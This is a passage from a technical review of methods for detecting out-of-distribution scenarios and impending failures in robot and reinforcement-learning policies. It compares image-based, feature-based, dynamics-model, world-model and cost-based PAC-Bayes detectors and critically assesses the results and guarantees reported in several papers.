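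Rajaprakash and colleagues tried to make a detector more tolerant of harmless changes by including altered scenes in the data used to train it and set its thresholds. The detector learns from runs labeled as successes or failures, so it can in principle learn that a new object on the table need not matter. Adding runs with distracting objects and reworded instructions improved its average F1 score in all four combinations of policy and setting. For π₀ on a real robot, F1 rose from 0.41 to 0.54, still below the 0.73 scored by a rule that predicts failure in every run. Adding more kinds of changes, such as dim light or a red, blue or marble tabletop, generally gave worse results than using only the distracting objects and reworded instructions.

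### Running the detector on the policy's own features

One possible remedy is to give the detector the policy's internal features instead of the image. A policy doesn't need the wall color to drive through a gap, so its features might leave the color out.

But training doesn't necessarily remove irrelevant features. It adjusts a feature only to the extent that the network's output depends on it. Suppose a network starts with a feature that tracks brightness, and the next layer gives this feature almost no weight. Training then has little effect on the feature, and the policy's actions hardly depend on it. A detector that computes a distance over all features will still react when the wall is a new color. This explanation fits the results of Römer and colleagues, whose two novelty detectors used the policy's embeddings and still flagged most successful runs under new lighting.

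The features can also leave out something important. Let h(x) be the features of image x and s the anomaly score. If h(x) = h(x′) for two images, then s(h(x)) = s(h(x′)) for any choice of detector, and the policy acts the same way on both images. So if the policy fails because its features omit an object, a detector that uses those features can't detect the object either.

### The coin that moved

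*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested both kinds of input on the platform game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. This problem is known as goal misgeneralization. In the test levels, the coin was in a random place, and the agent often jumped over it and kept going.

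At each time step, the agent could ask a second agent, which had trained on the test levels, to choose the next action. Across 1,000 levels, Trinh and colleagues compared several rules for when to ask. Because help should be used sparingly, they compared the rules at equal rates of asking.

Rules based on uncertainty about the action mostly triggered requests for help at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already missed the coin. Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep SVDD, which scores an input by its distance from a fixed center. They fitted one version to raw images and another to the features in the agent's second-to-last layer.

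The raw-image version barely improved on the action-based rules. Trinh and colleagues suggest that this is because the coin covers too few pixels relative to the background, the ground and the monsters. The feature version did clearly better, but they found no link between its help requests and the appearance of a coin in the middle of the level. Its requests were spread throughout the level, as were those of a random rule, which performed about as well as the Deep SVDD versions. Early help is useful even when its timing is arbitrary, because the expert can steer the agent toward the coin before the agent passes it.

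To find out whether better timing was possible, Trinh and colleagues trained two further helpers directly on the test levels, which a developer could not do in practice. One received the raw image and the other the agent's features. Both far outperformed all the earlier rules, but they asked at different moments:

| Input to the helper | Asks when the coin is present | Asks when the coin is absent |
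|---|---|---|
| Raw image | 11.4% of the time | 0% |
| Agent's features | 6.1% of the time | 13.4% |

The helper given the raw image made requests only when the coin was there. The one given the agent's features made requests near ledges, which worked because many coins in the test levels were on ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features don't represent the coin at all. This is plausible because the agent could earn every reward in training by running to the wall.

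However, the evidence for this conclusion is indirect. Asking near ledges worked, so training may have done little to make the helper use a faint trace of the coin in the features. A more direct test would be to train a classifier to tell from the features alone whether a coin is on the screen.

### Asking for help in 19 environments

CoinRun is a single game with one kind of change. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, presents YRC-Bench, which compares 23 methods for deciding when to hand control to an expert and when to take it back. Its 19 environments are 3 grid navigation tasks, 11 video games and 5 robot manipulation tasks. The test tasks are larger or harder than the training tasks or, in the manipulation tasks, include new object shapes and colors.

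Each step of help lowers the agent's score. If the expert earns a reward of 10 in 50 steps, or 0.2 per step, a penalty setting of 0.5 subtracts 0.1 for each step of help. Danesh and colleagues combine the results for several penalty settings into one number.

Deep SVDD was tested on seven kinds of input: the raw observation, the agent's hidden features, its action probabilities and every combination of these. Simple rules based on the agent's outputs, such as asking for help when the top action probability is low, significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, at a rate tuned in advance, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, and no method came first in more than three.

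The clearest comparison of inputs comes from an oracle trained by reinforcement learning on the test tasks with access to the expert. Including the raw observation improved the oracle in 15 of 19 environments. The advantage was small in the grid tasks, whose observations are simple enough that the agent's features already contain most of what matters. This result supports the idea that an agent's features leave out useful information. It doesn't show that a novelty detector would do better with raw images, because the oracle learned from rewards which parts of the image mattered and Deep SVDD's training included no such signal.

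Deep SVDD's poor results also call for some caution because Danesh and colleagues used a software library's default settings without tuning them. In their main text, the agent hands over control when a state is far from the center, but in their appendix it does so when the anomaly score is *below* the threshold. If the appendix is accurate, the agent asked for help in the most familiar states, though the discrepancy may just be a writing error.

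### Choosing between images and features

A raw image contains both the moved coin and the new wallpaper, and a novelty score gives more weight to the wallpaper. The policy's features may contain less of the wallpaper, but they may also lack the coin. Using two detectors still means trading false alarms against missed changes. The operator gets the false alarms of both if either one can raise the alarm, while requiring both to agree means the system misses everything that either one misses.

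Missing information is only part of the problem, because policies' internal numbers often contain more information than a novelty score extracts. In a YRC-Bench task where a robot packs pairs of objects into boxes, an oracle that received only the agent's action probabilities scored 0.83, while the best method without access to the test tasks scored 0.73. The CoinRun helper that relied on the agent's features also far outperformed Deep SVDD on the same features. Both of the better methods had used the test tasks to learn when help is useful.

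Recorded failures can help in a similar way. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) fits monitors to a robot policy's features using both successful and failed runs. One monitor caught 99% of failures and raised false alarms in only 3% of successful runs, but its median alarm came 10 steps after the failure began.

How well such monitors work depends on the kinds of failure in their training data. Mahato and Ren trained one on episodes in which a black rectangle hid part of the image. In failed episodes of that kind, it distinguished the steps shortly before a failure from earlier steps with an AUROC of 0.97, though the test reused the tasks and starting positions from training. When the image jittered instead, the AUROC fell to 0.69.

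## Can a detector judge a scenario by how it behaves over time?

A detector can check whether the agent's actions still have the effects they had in training, rather than whether the scene looks familiar. For example, adding weight to a box changes how far it slides when a robot arm pushes it, but changing the wallpaper doesn't. Such a detector usually relies on a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.

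### Predicting the next state

In 2023, Haider and colleagues introduced a detector called the Probabilistic Ensemble Dynamics Model (PEDM). It works in five steps:

1. Run the frozen policy for 50 episodes in the undisturbed environment and record every transition. Set five of these episodes aside.
2. Train five neural networks on the rest. Given a state and an action, each network outputs a bell curve for every number in the next state. The networks start from different random weights, and each trains on its own random sample of the transitions.
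3. While the agent is in use, draw 200 possible next states from each network for every action, or 1,000 in total.
4. Compute the mean squared error between each of these predictions and the state that actually follows. The smallest error is the anomaly score.
5. Raise an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold based on the five episodes set aside.

Suppose a cart is at 1.00 meters, and all five networks expect the next push to move it to 1.10, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The 1,000 samples then range from about 1.04 to 1.16. If the cart ends up at 1.13, some sample is almost exactly right and the score is close to zero. If it ends up at 1.30, even the nearest sample is off by about 0.14, so the score is 0.14² = 0.02. (The numbers are invented.)

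Haider and colleagues take the smallest error because one correct prediction is enough to show that an outcome was possible. With enough samples, at least one prediction would be close to any outcome, even an abnormal one, but the researchers did not see this with 200 samples per network.

They also tried a score that uses only the spread of the predictions, without comparing them to what happened. Its AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.74. They suspect that in abnormal states the networks often make similar mistakes with high confidence, which keeps the spread small.

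### Severe and minor disturbances

Haider and colleagues tested PEDM on four simulated tasks: CartPole, the running robot HalfCheetah, and two robot arms, Pusher and Reacher. They changed the mass of the robot's body, scaled the policy's actions, added either a constant or random noise to the actions, or applied an outside force. Each disturbance started at a random time and lasted until the end of the episode.

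The table compares PEDM's AUROC with that of two detectors that ignore actions. One measures the distance to the nearest recorded states, and the other fits a single multivariate bell curve to the recorded data.

| Task | PEDM, severe | Nearest states, severe | Bell curve, severe | PEDM, minor | Bell curve, minor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
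| Pusher | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Reacher | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.43 |

PEDM mostly failed to detect minor disturbances, which Haider and colleagues consider acceptable because these changed the policy's reward by no more than 1%.

An AUROC of 0.27 means that the bell-curve detector usually gave normal steps higher anomaly scores than disturbed ones. Haider and colleagues trace this to the start of the episode. In CartPole and Pusher, the robot moves briefly from its starting position to a stable one and then stays there. Few recorded states come from this first movement, so a detector that measures how common a state is gives them high anomaly scores.

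Suppose the first 20 steps of an episode score 5 and all later steps score 1, whether disturbed or not. If the disturbance begins after 40 steps, half of the normal steps score 5 and half score 1. Every disturbed step then scores lower than the first half and the same as the second. Counting a tie as half a win, the AUROC is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, although the detector did not respond to the disturbance. Drift in the scores can also make a detector look better than it is. According to *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, one detector's AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.54 in a matched-time comparison, mainly because drift had inflated the original figure.

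PEDM works with physical states, so it does not react to wallpaper, but it can raise a different kind of false alarm. On CartPole, its AUROC was 0.96 even though the policy corrected for the severe disturbances and lost only 2% of its reward. The pole stays upright, so the states look ordinary, but each movement of the cart has a different effect from the one the networks predict, which raises the anomaly score. Haider and colleagues consider this sensitivity an advantage. On Reacher, PEDM detected an outside force that had barely reduced the reward, which could give an early warning if the force grew.

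The threshold was less reliable than the scores. Setting it to the highest score in the five held-out episodes gave an F1 of 0.92 on CartPole but 0.60 on HalfCheetah. Setting it to the mean score gave 0.62 and 0.83. HalfCheetah's episodes are longer, so its threshold came from 5,000 steps, compared with 1,000 for CartPole, and the highest score in a larger sample tends to be higher. A percentile would be more stable because, unlike the maximum, it doesn't keep rising as data accumulate.

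### New goals and starting positions

All of these disturbances changed the dynamics. Haider and colleagues did not test new goals or starting positions. PEDM has no direct way to detect these, since a moved goal leaves the dynamics unchanged.

A new starting position can trigger an alarm only if the networks predict poorly there. Suppose a cart stayed between 0 and 1 meter in training and now starts at 5 meters. If a network has learned that a push moves the cart 0.1 meters from any position, it will predict correctly and the score will stay low. If it has only fitted the recorded positions, it may predict badly and trigger an alarm. The policy may perform equally badly in both cases, so a better dynamics model can make the detector worse at recognizing positions that were absent from the policy's training.

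Prashant and colleagues designed a detector to catch both unfamiliar states and changed dynamics. It uses a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), which compresses the next state and rebuilds it, using the current state as another input. "Variational" means the encoder outputs a probability distribution over codes instead of a single code. The CVAE learns from transitions in the training environment, so it should rebuild the next state well for common transitions. Its error should be high if the outcome is unusual or the agent rarely visited the current state in training.

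Prashant and colleagues tested the detector on four tasks, with 2,000 episodes each. Its AUROC for detecting changed dynamics was between 0.73 and 0.81, compared with 0.65 to 0.80 for PEDM. For unfamiliar states, its AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.94, compared with 0.76 to 0.88 for UBOOD, the earlier detector based on uncertainty about value. UBOOD was better at detecting these states on one of the four tasks.

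### What a conformal threshold guarantees

Prashant and colleagues also claim to guarantee a detection rate using conformal prediction, which starts with a calibration set, a list of scores from normal data. If a new score comes from the same source and the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the new score is equally likely to take any rank. With 99 calibration scores, it has a 5 in 100 chance of exceeding the 95th lowest. This holds for any distribution of scores, so it provides a limit on false alarms.

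Prashant and colleagues use five CVAEs in their detector. They set the threshold so that a share δ of the CVAEs' errors on normal transitions lies below it. The detector raises an alarm if all five errors for a new transition are at or above the threshold. They say this guarantees a true positive rate of 1 − δ, meaning that the detector catches at least that share of out-of-distribution transitions.

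A calibration set of normal errors can't support this claim on its own, because it contains no information about abnormal errors. With δ = 0.1, a single CVAE would flag 90% of normal transitions. It would flag at least 90% of abnormal ones if their errors were generally at least as large as normal errors, but nothing guarantees that. Requiring all five CVAEs to agree lowers both rates. If the CVAEs' errors were independent, the detector would flag 0.9⁵ = 59% of normal transitions. It would flag the same share of abnormal transitions whose errors look normal, well short of the claimed 90%.

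Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings a high false positive rate, and they use several CVAEs to reduce the false positives. Their experiments report AUROC, which does not depend on any particular threshold, so they don't test the guarantee.

Even a guarantee about false alarms requires the calibration data to match the conditions of use. *Foresight* (2026), which presents a failure detector for robots, lists this requirement as a limitation of its conformal threshold. The guarantee also assumes exchangeable data, but successive steps of an episode aren't exchangeable because each depends on the one before. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) acknowledges violating this assumption but reports that its threshold worked well in practice.

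### Disturbances that single steps don't reveal

Ordinary sensor noise varies randomly from one reading to the next, while a smudged lens can distort every reading in the same way. Nasvytis and colleagues argue that detectors based on single-step errors, such as PEDM, miss disturbances that are correlated over time. They tested this with noise that follows the formula

Yₜ = φYₜ₋₁ + εₜ

Here εₜ is a new random value at each step. If φ is 0, each noise value is independent of the last, and if φ is 0.95, the noise changes slowly. The policy trained with independent noise. At a random time during each test episode, the researchers made the noise correlated but kept its overall size the same.

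In the simplest test, the agent observes only noise. If the noise is independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, the best prediction of the next value is always 0. A model that has learned to predict 0 makes errors of the same size after the noise becomes correlated, because each value still has the same mean and variance. PEDM's AUROC on this test was 0.51, about the same as guessing.

Longer stretches reveal the change. Independent values tend to cancel out, so the average of ten has a variance of 1/10 = 0.10. With φ = 0.95, neighboring values are usually on the same side of zero, so they cancel less, and the variance of the average is about 0.85.

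### Judging ten steps at a time

Nasvytis and colleagues propose DEXTER (Detection via Extraction of Time Series Representations), a detector that uses the last ten states. For each variable in the state, such as a position or velocity, it computes 794 features of the ten values, including the minimum, the number of peaks and measures of correlation over time.

An isolation forest then scores the features. It repeatedly splits the training data at random points and counts the cuts needed to separate a given value from the rest. Values that need few cuts get high anomaly scores. For example, among the values 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 9.0, the first random cut between the lowest and highest isolates 9.0 with probability 7.7/8 = 96%. DEXTER uses one forest for each number in the state and averages their scores.

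Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *DEEDEE*, replace the 794 features with two. One is the average of the window. The other measures how close the latest value is to the nine before it:

k = s · exp(−d/σ²), where d = Σᵢ (x₁₀ − xᵢ)²

The constants s and σ set the sensitivity. The abstract calls the average "episode-wise", but the method computes both features over ten-step windows.

Aljaafari and colleagues leave open why DEEDEE detects correlated noise without measuring correlation. The noise formula suggests that it can do so because both features respond to correlation indirectly. Correlation raises the variance of the window's average from 0.10 to about 0.85, and it lowers the expected value of d from 18 to about 4, because the latest value stays close to the ones before it.

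The table shows AUROCs from some of the tests. The first four rows use strong noise that becomes correlated from one step to the next.

| Disturbance | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, noise in observations | 0.60 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Reacher, noise in observations | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| CartPole, noise in the physical state | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Reacher, noise in the physical state | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.77 |
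| Reacher, severe noise in actions | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Reacher, severe outside force | 0.98 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

DEXTER and DEEDEE usually do better than PEDM when the noise becomes correlated, but PEDM does better on most of the severe changes to the dynamics. Neither DEXTER nor DEEDEE uses the agent's actions, so they can miss a disturbance that the policy counteracts.

DEEDEE's main advantage is speed. Training on 45 episodes took about 2 seconds, compared with 4 minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. The paper claims a 600-fold reduction in computing, approximately, which roughly matches the difference in training time from DEXTER. DEEDEE trains about 110 times faster than PEDM.

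### Adding up weak evidence

Ten steps may still be too few to show a small change. The cumulative sum method (CUSUM) adds up scores over a longer period. In the version used with DEXTER, the sum changes at each step according to

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Aₜ − Ā)

where Aₜ is the current anomaly score and Ā is the average score on normal data. The detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold. Suppose normal scores vary between 0.5 and 1.5 around an average of 1.0, and a fault raises the average to 1.3. Most individual scores still look normal, but the sum grows by about 0.3 per step and passes a threshold of 3 after about 11 steps.

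Mittag and colleagues describe a version that also subtracts a fixed slack at each step, so that small random deviations don't accumulate. With a slack of 0.1, the sum in the example grows by only 0.2 per step and the alarm comes after about 16 steps. CUSUM suits lasting changes better than brief ones, because a single score of 3 adds only 2 to the sum, which then shrinks.

Nasvytis and colleagues chose the threshold so that only 1% of normal episodes should cause an alarm. This lets an operator see how often the agent will stop for no reason, which a per-step limit doesn't show directly. The detector adds up each score's difference from the average and resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative, but their pseudocode calculates the threshold without these resets. If scores differ from the average by −3, −2 and +4, the sum never rises above zero without resets but reaches 4 with them.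 If the actual code also leaves out the resets when calculating the threshold, more than 1% of normal episodes will cause alarms.

They also added CUSUM to PEDM and measured how many steps each detector took to raise an alarm. If a detector missed a disturbance, they counted the delay as lasting until the end of the episode, about 200 steps.

| Disturbance | PEDM with CUSUM | DEXTER with CUSUM |
|---|---|---|
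| CartPole, strong correlated noise in observations | 199 | 15 |
| CartPole, severe noise in actions | 2 | 69 |
| CartPole, severe outside force | 1 | 200 |
| CartPole, minor noise in actions | 76 | 42 |
| Reacher, severe outside force | 201 | 55 |

Waiting for more evidence is a disadvantage when disturbances on CartPole are severe. PEDM detected them in 1 to 3 steps, while DEXTER needed 50 or more. Nasvytis and colleagues suggest combining the two detectors. On Reacher, however, PEDM almost never raised an alarm about the outside force, despite an AUROC of 0.98. Its scores clearly rose after the disturbance, but their sum apparently did not reach the threshold.

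DEXTER raised alarms about minor disturbances on CartPole after 42 to 48 steps. These disturbances did not affect the policy's reward in the experiments of Haider and colleagues, so an operator would probably consider the alarms false. Oddly, DEXTER took slightly longer, 50 to 53 steps, to detect three of the five severe disturbances. The missing reset could explain this if many alarms were unrelated to the disturbance. Scores that rise during every episode could also produce this pattern, because the disturbed steps always come last.

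### Five seconds before an alarm

A driving experiment shows what such delays can mean in practice. Gardille and Ahmad (2023), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via OOD Dynamics Detection in Autonomous Driving System*, trained an agent to brake for obstacles in the driving simulator CARLA. The agent receives its speed and the distance to the obstacle, which a separate network estimates from camera images. A dynamics model predicts the next state, and a statistical test checks whether its errors are biased in one direction:

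τ = D̄ / (σ/√T)

D̄ is the average of the last T errors and σ is their usual standard deviation. If a fault adds 3 centimeters to each error and σ is 10 centimeters, τ is 0.3 after one step and 2.1 after 50, which is about the level needed for 5% significance. The test assumes the errors are independent and overstates the evidence if they are correlated.

The AUROC was 0.82 when the car accelerated 10% more strongly than in training, and 0.93 when the weather changed from clear midday to heavy rain at sunset. Both changes caused some collisions. But the test needed more than 50 samples, taken every 0.1 seconds. Detection therefore took about five seconds, during which a car at 50 kilometers per hour travels about 70 meters.

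The rain was a visual change, but it justified the alarm because it made the vision network overestimate the distance to the obstacle. If every estimate is 20% too high, the estimated distance shrinks by 1.2 meters when the car moves only 1 meter, which conflicts with its measured speed. A new color that doesn't affect the estimated distance would not change the score. The method would miss some dangerous errors, such as when every estimate is exactly 5 meters too high, because the estimated distance would still shrink at the expected rate.

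### Does predicting images bring the visual false alarms back?

Many agents work directly with images and have no separate estimate of distance or position. They can learn a world model, which predicts future observations from past ones and the agent's actions. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (Domberg and Schildbach, 2025) trains agents with DreamerV3, an algorithm that learns a world model along with the policy, and keeps the world model running after training. At each step, the world model predicts the next 16 observations. The anomaly score is the average difference between these predictions and the actual observations, so the complete score is available only 16 steps later.

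The prediction error rose when researchers increased gravity by 50%, when a force pushed a simulated lander off course and when they hit a real quadcopter with a broomstick. The lander's world model used images, and the other two used measurements such as position and velocity. In another test, the error peaked at about 1.5 while a simulated arm picked up a ball normally, but a later elbow fault raised it only from about 0.4 to 1.0. A fixed threshold low enough to catch the fault would also have flagged the normal pickup. A later paper, *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026), found a simple threshold sufficient because its prediction errors stayed mostly flat over time.

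A detector that predicts images can again raise false alarms about new wallpaper. The world model compresses each image into a code and predicts from that code. If the code can't represent the new wallpaper, every predicted image will get the wall wrong, even if the predicted motion of the box is right. Domberg and Schildbach advise against using raw pixel differences to compare images because they may not match how people judge similarity. They also note that their method detects abnormal situations but can't interpret them.

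Zollicoffer and colleagues compare the world model's internal descriptions of the scene instead of pixels. Let z be the description of the current situation, h the history of images and actions, and x the new image. KL(p ‖ q) measures how far distribution p is from distribution q. The detector raises an alarm if this inequality fails:

KL(p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|h)) ≤ KL(p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z)) − KL(p(z|h,x) ‖ p(z|x))

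The left side is the surprise, or how much the new image changes what the model expected from the history. The right side is how much the image alone helps the model, compared with no information. In an ordinary situation, the left side might be 2 and the right side 30 − 5 = 25. After a sudden change, the left side might be 40 and the right side 45 − 20 = 25, which causes an alarm because the left side is larger. The comparison needs no tuned threshold, though Zollicoffer and colleagues call it a useful approximation and not a strict guarantee.

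The detector had a false positive rate of at most 1%, but only in unchanged environments. In Freeway, a video game about crossing a busy road, Zollicoffer and colleagues turned all the cars black. The detector flagged the change at once, with an AUROC of at least 0.99, and the researchers counted this as a correct detection. But the new color does not change how the cars move, so the detection would be a false alarm for a policy that could still avoid them. Some physical changes were harder to detect. For a four-legged robot with stiffer joints, the AUROC was only 0.51.

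The detector also reacted to new starting positions. An agent trained to walk from left to right through a door had rarely seen the back of the door. When it started on the right, the world model treated this view as novel, although the environment's rules had not changed. In a related test, where the only real change was that the goal no longer worked, training the agent from both sides raised the detector's accuracy from 0.49 to 0.91.

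*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) provides more direct evidence about appearance. It studies models that predict internal representations of a video instead of its pixels. These representations could in principle leave out irrelevant colors. In one large model, V-JEPA2-G, changing a video's hue moved its representation in the first layer by 57% of the typical distance between unrelated videos, but in the last layer by only 8%. The representation still contained the color information, and a simple classifier could identify the type of appearance change with 98% accuracy.

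Color also affected the prediction errors. In three models that take actions into account, recoloring the scene raised the error even though the simulated physical state stayed the same. In a different test, with a smaller version of V-JEPA2, changing the hue of a whole clip slightly lowered the error. A harmless visual change can therefore cause a false alarm with one model and make a scene appear more normal with another.

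Hristov and colleagues then tested whether V-JEPA2-G's errors could be used to detect impossible events. In simulated videos, a falling ball reached either a solid platform or a gap, and then either stopped or kept falling. Stopping is possible only on the platform, but at both the platform and the gap, the average error was higher when the ball stopped than when it kept falling. A threshold chosen on separate clips flagged about 69% of the possible events, including every clip where the ball stopped on the platform. V-JEPA2 is a general video model, so a model trained in an agent's own environment might do better.

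Internal representations can still help detect changes in dynamics. In *Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard*, Zhao (2026) made the torso of a simulated walking robot three or five times heavier. Simple density models fitted to a frozen network's features reliably separated normal from altered conditions. The heavier robot looked almost the same, so these tests show little about how the detector would respond to a visual change such as a repainted floor. Detection also wasn't enough for the agent to adapt, since penalizing risky plans and retraining the controller either failed to improve its walking or made it worse under normal conditions.

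## Can a detector respond only to changes that hurt the task?

Detectors that score images or predicted motion can raise alarms about changes that don't hurt the robot's performance. Farid and colleagues avoid this by defining a scenario as out of distribution if the policy's expected cost is higher than in training. Their detector lets the robot attempt its task in several new environments and compares the costs with the level expected from training. New wallpaper can trigger an alarm only if the robot also performs worse.

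### A ceiling on the cost

Nobody knows the policy's true expected cost in training, C_D(π). Developers know its average over the training environments, C_S(π), but this figure is optimistic because they selected the policy for doing well in those environments. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") provides an upper bound on the true value. The method has five steps:

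1. Choose a distribution P₀ over policies before looking at the training environments, such as a bell curve over the weights of a neural network.
2. Use m training environments to adjust it to a new distribution P, whose policies have low costs. Penalize P for moving far from P₀.
3. Draw one policy π from P and freeze it.
4. Compute the upper bound on its expected cost.
5. Run the policy in n new environments and compare its average cost with the bound.

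The bound is

C̄ = C_S(π) + √R, where R = (D₂(P‖P₀) + ln(2√m / (δ/2)³)) / 2m

With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost is at most the average training cost plus a penalty. The penalty grows with D₂, which measures how far training moved the distribution over policies, because a distribution that moved further may have adapted more to quirks of the training environments. The penalty shrinks as the number of training environments grows.

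In an invented example, an arm fails in 6.4% of 10,000 training environments, each failure has a cost of 1, D₂ = 5 and δ = 0.01. Then R = (5 + 21.2)/20,000 = 0.0013, so the penalty is 0.036 and the bound is 0.064 + 0.036 = 0.10.

The arm now tries ten new objects and fails on five, so its failure rate of 0.50 exceeds the bound by 0.40. If its expected failure rate were still within the bound, the chance of seeing a rate this high would be at most exp(−2 × 10 × 0.40²) = 0.04. This is below the usual 5% level, so the detector raises an alarm. With four failures, the limit on that chance would be 0.17, and the detector would not raise an alarm.

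A second version of the detector subtracts a margin of error from the average cost and raises an alarm if the result is still above the bound. For ten attempts and a total false alarm rate of 5%, the margin is 0.401. Five failures give an average cost of 0.500, and subtracting the margin leaves 0.099, which is slightly too low to raise an alarm. Farid and colleagues found that the first version performed slightly better, but only the second lets developers set limits on both false alarms and missed changes.

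Both versions can also classify a new setting as within distribution, using a lower bound on the training cost, here 0.064 − 0.036 = 0.028. This takes far more evidence. By the same inequality, the arm would need about 1,900 attempts without a failure. A good policy in a harmless new setting will therefore usually get the third possible result, "unknown".

### Mugs, bowls and obstacles

Farid and colleagues trained a simulated arm to grasp mugs, using 500 mugs and images from an overhead depth camera. They report a bound of 0.10 on its failure rate, but their printed formula gives a penalty of at least 0.14 for 500 environments. They may have used a tighter version of the formula or counted environments differently.

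When bowls replaced the mugs, both detectors raised an alarm after four bowls in simulation and three on a real arm. They also raised alarms when the mugs' positions varied over a larger area, at 0.4 meters or more in simulation and at 0.5 meters on the real arm.

The drone experiments compared the method with two detectors designed for classifiers. The drone's policy receives a depth image and assigns probabilities to a set of prerecorded maneuvers, so the maximum softmax probability and the largest logit can both serve as scores. In one test, each environment contained four randomly placed obstacles. This differed from training, but the policy's expected cost was only 0.02 lower. The softmax detector flagged 100% of the test sets and the logit detector flagged 98.6%, while the cost-based detectors flagged 0.1%.

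The classifier detectors also flagged environments that were clearly easier than those in training. They exceeded the intended false alarm rate even in new environments from the training distribution, so their thresholds may have been part of the problem. They also had less information than the cost-based detectors, which used the outcomes of ten flights. When a change was only slightly harmful, the classifier detectors flagged more of the test sets than the cost-based detectors did.

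The harmless change in this test was a different arrangement of obstacles. Depth images contain no color or lighting, so the experiment did not test changes in either.

On a real drone, wind from a fan triggered an alarm at the strongest setting, about 5 meters per second. The depth images don't show wind, so a detector that uses only the policy's output could not have detected it. Ten flights with narrower gaps between obstacles did not trigger an alarm. The chance of such costs under training conditions was at most 0.19, which is suggestive but above the 5% level.

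### Damage before the alarm

The method requires the robot to measure how well it did the task at the end of each episode. Farid and colleagues consider this a fairly mild assumption, because a depth sensor can measure how close a drone came to an obstacle and a force sensor can detect whether a gripper is holding something. But some failures are discovered too late, as when a robot packs a glass too loosely and nobody finds out until a customer opens the box.

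The alarm also depends on things going wrong. With a bound of 0.10, one failed grasp gives exp(−2 × 0.9²) = 0.20, which is too high to trigger an alarm, while two failures in two attempts give 0.04, which is low enough. Waiting for a second failure is acceptable when a robot is grasping bowls, but a drone that has crashed may not get a second attempt. A graded cost helps because it rises whenever the drone passes close to an obstacle, so several near misses can cause an alarm before any crash. It doesn't help with dangers that produce no near misses, such as failed brakes on an empty highway.

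The 5% limit on false alarms applies to a single check on a batch of fixed size. If an operator repeats the test after every episode, the probability of at least one false alarm grows and can exceed 5%.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) argue that a warning system for machine learning models in general should ignore benign shifts and allow continuous monitoring without extra false alarms. Their method uses confidence sequences, which are ranges for the model's average loss that hold at all times at once. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that a related method is expected to raise an alarm sooner when a shift increases the loss more. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) continues this line of work. A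 monitor that relies on observed losses can't prevent the first losses, because it has to observe them before it can raise an alarm.

Farid and colleagues acknowledge that their robot may have to fail before it detects a change. They suggest predicting costs in advance to avoid this.

### Predicting a failure within the episode

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) ran a finished policy in thousands of environments, recorded which episodes failed, and trained a second network to predict failure from the robot's images. The predictor makes an error if it predicts failure at any point in a successful episode or gives no warning before a failure.

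PAC-Bayes theory again provides a bound, this time on the predictor's error rate. The bound treats each episode as a single data point because episodes are independent of each other, while successive images are not. When failures are rare, a predictor can have a low error rate by never predicting one, so the researchers also derived separate bounds for missed failures and false alarms, and developed a way to weight missed failures more heavily in training.

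| Task | Policy's failure rate | Bound on predictor's errors | Errors in simulation | Errors on the real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone, random obstacles | 25.3% | 12.8% | 10.1% | 1 of 15 |
| Drone, hidden obstacles | 51.4% | 15.4% | 12.5% | 2 of 15 |
| Arm, best policy | 12.4% | 8.7% | 5.8% | 2 of 30 |
| Arm, middle policy | 22.3% | 13.0% | 10.1% | 4 of 30 |
| Arm, worst policy | 48.5% | 14.2% | 11.8% | 4 of 30 |

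The drone needs about half a second to stop and receives 20 images per second, so a warning has to come about ten images before a collision. In the 30 real flights, the predictor missed no failures. To identify false alarms, the researchers repeated each interrupted flight without the predictor. Of the flights with hidden obstacles, six would have succeeded without the predictor, and it stopped two of them.

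These bounds apply only to environments from the distribution used to train the predictor. They cover a new layout of obstacles but not wind, which the depth images would not show anyway. The failure predictor can warn before a failure, while the cost-based detector can respond to any change that raises the cost, but only after the cost has occurred.

Farid, Snyder and colleagues point out that an extremely unlikely environment can be benign. They did not test whether their predictor would raise a false alarm in one. Training included mugs in random colors, which could teach the predictor to ignore those colors but not to ignore a new tablecloth.

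### Keeping only what the actions need

A developer may have no failures to learn from. In *InFeR*, Wang, Loo and Hsu (2025) developed a detector for robots that learn to navigate by imitating successful demonstrations. They retrain the policy so that its internal description of an image contains little beyond what it needs to choose an action. Unlike ordinary training, this discourages the policy from encoding irrelevant details such as wall color.

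The policy turns each observation o into a bell curve over a list of internal numbers z. Training maximizes

I(A; Z) − β I(Z; O)

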